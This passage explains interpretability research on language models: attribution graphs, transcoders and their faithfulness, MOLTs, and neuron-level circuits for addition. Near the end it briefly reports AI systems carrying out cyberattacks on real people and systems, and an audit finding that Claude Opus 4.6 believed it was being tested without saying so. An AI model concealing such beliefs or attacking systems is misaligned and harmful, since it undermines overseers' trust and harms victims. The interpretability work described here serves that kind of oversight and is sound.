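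Finally, they test the graph on the original model. They change the activations of a group of features, often to the negative of their usual values, and measure the effect on later features and the output. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. However, the procedure nearly guarantees agreement for direct connections, so tests of indirect effects and the model's final answer are more informative.

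### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

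The graph has both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and this "say a capital" group then jointly activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before running any interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

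They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because the model combined the new state with the rest of the original prompt to reach the right capital. If the shortcut alone had produced the answer, changing the state should have made no difference.

Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, gives similar results. In a review of work by several organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that it also has both a route through Texas and a shortcut. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes interventions on a Dallas graph in a public web interface. Suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" step made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York.

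### Where the graphs fall short

The Dallas case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Error nodes sometimes block an explanation, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

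The graphs also take attention patterns as given. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. The 2021 paper could explain this through induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their result might be seen as a regression. On multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly shows the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it recognized that option as correct.

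Another limitation is that each graph covers a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", researchers at the company Goodfire found a feature that was active only for years ending in a number close to 11. To learn how the model handles other years, they would need graphs for many prompts.

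Ameisen and colleagues found the fixed dot products hard to interpret, although in principle they should provide this general picture because they do not depend on the prompt. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large dot product by accident. A feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections to apparently unrelated features.

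The weights became much clearer when the researchers looked only at features active in two-digit addition. One kind responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. In Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which suggests that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately.

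Finally, the graphs show only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and it suppresses them when it recognizes a familiar name. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst has to know to look for inactive features.

### Open tools and transcoders

Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its Fellows program led the project, in collaboration with Decode Research. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version that people can use without programming. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August.

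Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the library behind it. It finds the graph for a prompt, displays it and runs interventions, and it works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. It does not train transcoders, so users need a set that someone has already trained for their model. In 2026, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, on the public index of Python software, listed the following sets for version 0.5.0:

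| Model | Size | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer; cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
| gpt-oss | 20B | Cross-layer |

The Gemma 3 transcoders require a slower, experimental version of the software.

Most of the larger models have only per-layer transcoders, likely because CLTs take so much memory and compute to train. A cross-layer feature needs a decoder for every later layer, so the memory for decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, trained on more text, would take about 3,800 hours. Per-layer transcoders may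 be an acceptable substitute. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs were better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically so.

Some newer tools also try to explain attention, which transcoders leave out. The research group OpenMOSS has developed "complete replacement models", which add sparse, interpretable attention units to the transcoders. Neuronpedia offers graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, where users can trace which features led an attention unit to attend to a particular token.

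## Whether the replacements compute what the MLP computes

In transcoders trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features involved in addition act like a lookup table. For example, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" promotes answers ending in 5. Haiku's own MLP layers might add in the same way, or they might follow a general rule whose results a large enough table can imitate. Training doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it rewards the transcoder only for predicting the layer's output with few active features. Suppressing the feature changed Haiku's answer, which shows that the model uses the information carried by the feature's direction, but not how the layer computed that information.

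Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement reaches its outputs by the same computation as the original. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) writes that he underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, and can do that well without explaining how they arose, but a transcoder is supposed to describe the layer's computation. If it gets the right outputs by a different computation, it may mislead researchers about what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs.

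### A feature the original lacks

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, all equal to the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

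p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This feature detects p and outputs p. The features that would normally handle the first three coordinates shifted so that they stayed off for this input. The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement, since one active feature now does the work of three. But the original layer gives p no special treatment, so the transcoder has memorized something that the layer has not.

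The difference appears when the input changes slightly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the extra feature gives exactly the right output on p. If the third coordinate falls to 0.9, the original layer returns (1, 1, 0.9) in the first three coordinates, but the feature returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). For these coordinates, the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each input, has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere.

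Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians for a real model would take a great deal of compute. Instead, one can nudge the input in a random direction v and compare the two responses, J_MLP v and J_transcoder v, because the average over many directions is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, this method removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly inaccurate.

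Olah presents all this as preliminary. A transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by learning features that are barely active but have large weights, since these affect the Jacobian much more than the output. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the layer's Jacobian will contain small traces of those other things, and a good explanation should probably leave them out.

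### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder has more room to diverge, because its features can write directly to later layers and so bypass a real intermediate step.

In early 2026, researchers used a two-layer network with hand-set weights to show that a transcoder can match a network's outputs without computing them the same way. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its first layer computes the two XORs, using neurons such as ReLU(a − b − 1), and its second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, whereas per-layer transcoders preserved the two steps.

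The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because having an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together, which grows only with the square root of their number. Four decoders of length 1 in one feature therefore have a combined length of 2, compared with a total of 4 if each belonged to a separate feature.

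The evidence from real models is much weaker. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had roughly equal numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how the model completes a passage from the MIT software license with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them made the model write "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested pure memorization.

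The intervention gives some reason to prefer the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer transcoder could have added steps that the model doesn't perform. The work was also a one-week project. A lookup table is far easier to build for 16 possible inputs than for ordinary text.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Anthropic researchers also tried a different kind of replacement in 2025. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue that transcoders "shatter" a computation into too many small pieces. Their main example is addition, where a lookup table is accurate in a sense but misses the structure of the calculation and needs an enormous number of features.

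Their replacement, called MOLT, learns a set of linear transforms and applies only a few of them to each token:

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

For each transform t, the activation function φ determines whether the transform is on and how strongly, and the matrices U_t and V_t determine what it does to the residual stream vector x. The direction a transform writes in depends on x, while a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction. One transform could in principle apply the same operation to many different numbers, whereas a transcoder would need a feature for each case.

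A full d × d matrix for every transform would take too many weights, so the researchers limited each one's rank (the number of independent directions it can write to). For every transform of rank 512 there were two of rank 256, and so on down to sixteen of rank 32. A closely related design, Mixture of Decoders, keeps the full rank and saves weights by sharing many of them among the transforms. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that low-rank transforms have narrower, more interpretable roles, but had not tested this.

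On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders with the same number of active units, even when the transcoders used 1,024 times as much training compute and, by the researchers' scaling rule, had 32 times as many weights. But the comparison counts a rank-512 transform as one active unit, the same as a transcoder feature, which can write in only one direction. The researchers also warn that poor tuning may have worsened the largest transcoders' results.

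They compared Jacobians on another model, the 18-layer one from the circuit-tracing work. MOLTs matched the MLP layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and larger transcoders matched it worse than smaller ones. Part of the reason is that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features, while a few active transforms can produce a much higher rank.

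MOLTs are harder to interpret, however. It is easy to see when a transform is active (one responds to periods, another to Spanish text), but much harder to say what it does. The researchers looked at the pairs of SAE features that each transform connected most strongly, and found them as confusing as the raw weights between transcoder features. Attribution graphs helped in some cases, but in others the transforms seemed to add nothing. For example, a "France" transform carried the effect of a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. MOLTs may therefore be closer to the original computation without making it much easier to understand.

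### Neurons as a baseline

The model's own neurons avoid the problem of faithfulness because they are the units the layer computes with. Researchers had mostly set them aside because they seemed too polysemantic and circuits built from them seemed too large.

Arora and colleagues argue that the second reason rested partly on a poor comparison. Earlier work on circuits had treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons, and circuits built from them had to be about 100 times larger in the subject-verb agreement test. SAE features still did somewhat better than actual neurons on that test, but a better way of choosing the neurons closed most of the gap.

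The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect by averaging over several points between two versions of the input, which is slow and can be noisy. The alternative, RelP, freezes attention and normalization, as attribution graphs do, and also the sigmoid part of each SiLU. What remains is simple enough to score every neuron in a single backward pass:

score = change in activation × gradient of the output

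RelP also needs a rule for gated neurons, because they multiply two values. If SiLU(gate) is 2 and the up value is 3, the activation is 6. Crediting each factor with the whole product would give a total of 12, twice the activation, so RelP halves the credit passed back through each factor.

With RelP, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when they set all the other neurons to their average values. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that the ten most active neurons reproduce little of a layer's output, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on a particular answer.

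They also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP identified 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On 50 similar questions, changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But the researchers left the other 234 neurons unexplained, and they acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

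### How 28 neurons add

Addition is the best example so far of explaining an MLP layer through its neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than counting six steps around the circle in which it represents the months.

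The researchers tested this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

The addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18. The researchers first located the small set of directions that carry the sum, then looked for neurons whose output weights point mainly along them. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting these to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left accuracy at 86%.

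The neurons form groups, each of which represents the sum n as an angle on a circle:

angle = 360° × n / T

The period T is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, depending on the group. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle is 72° when T is 10, which identifies the last digit as 2. When T is 100, the angle is about 79°, which distinguishes 22 from 12 or 32, though less sharply. Every neuron in a group adds a vector to the output, and together these vectors point to the correct angle. The shorter periods help separate neighboring numbers. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

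In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the neurons read one of the two numbers mainly through the gate and the other through the up value. Multiplying the gate by the up value is a natural way to combine angles, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. For plain addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both the gate and the up value, so the split is less clear.

This account covers only one operation in one layer, and it leaves out how the model turns 14 into February. It also does not show that Haiku's lookup-table features are unfaithful, because Haiku is a different model and may add differently.

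### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same addition neurons in three public transcoders for Llama's layer 18. Most of the features that wrote to the addition directions closely matched one of the 28 neurons. Removing the contributions of these features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the effect of removing the neurons. The other features that wrote to those directions had no strong effect.

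The researchers call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder point in similar directions to a single neuron's input and output weights, respectively (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers but often made up half or more of all feature activations in late ones. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder two thirds of the way through the model, they made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of the activations.

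Neuron features are faithful almost by definition, so it matters more whether the remaining features also correspond to anything in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in several ways, mainly on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

They first compared Jacobians, using a cosine similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. In Olah's example, the memorizing feature would score about 0.58 on the three coordinates it affects. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone. All its other features together scored only about 0.05. So the transcoder was not very faithful overall, and nearly all of its faithfulness came from features that copy neurons.

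They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. If a feature reflects something in the MLP layer, it should appear in both. In a dictionary of about one million features, only about 22,000 did. The layer has a similar number of neurons, 20,480 when each sign counts separately, but only about 10,500 of the stable features were neuron features. The other stable features might reflect real structure that single neurons do not capture.

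The starting weights also mattered a great deal. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the directions of neurons, the share of features whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries can therefore predict the layer about equally well, so Olah's concern applies to a real language model.

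Two public cross-layer transcoders show signs of the same problem. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this result as preliminary.

### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoders still reconstruct the MLP output more accurately than a similar number of neurons. Neurons can do better on KL divergence, which measures how much the replacement model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. But they do so only with an extra matrix that adjusts their output, and that matrix was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, so the comparison favors the neurons.

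Transcoder features also represent specific phrases much better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs and found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The text that most activated the feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most activated the neuron almost never did. It is uncertain whether the model itself has a unit for each pair. The transcoder may be separating information that the model keeps spread over many neurons, or it may be learning common phrases from its training text, like the repeated point in Olah's example.

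A translation example suggests that at least some of these features are useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron specifically for red, but some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are less active. In an automated test, their strongest activations were about as consistent as those of transcoder features, but examples from their whole range were noticeably less consistent.

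These results come from dense base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and mostly used English text and per-layer transcoders. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which have far more neurons and may divide up concepts differently. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched 20.1% of the word pairs. The study's Jacobian comparisons cover only very small changes in the input, and it includes no systematic human ratings.

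The company Goodfire has gone further in defending neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a related Goodfire result on mixture-of-experts models, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This shows that a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's performance, but not that each of those neurons has a single meaning.

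### Anthropic's change of priorities

While researchers were still debating which units to use, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking a complete explanation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team had focused more on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

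One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can learn less from reading their outputs. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and finding out may not require a full account of its MLP layers.

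Some newer tools describe what the residual stream contains but don't explain how the MLP layers computed it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.
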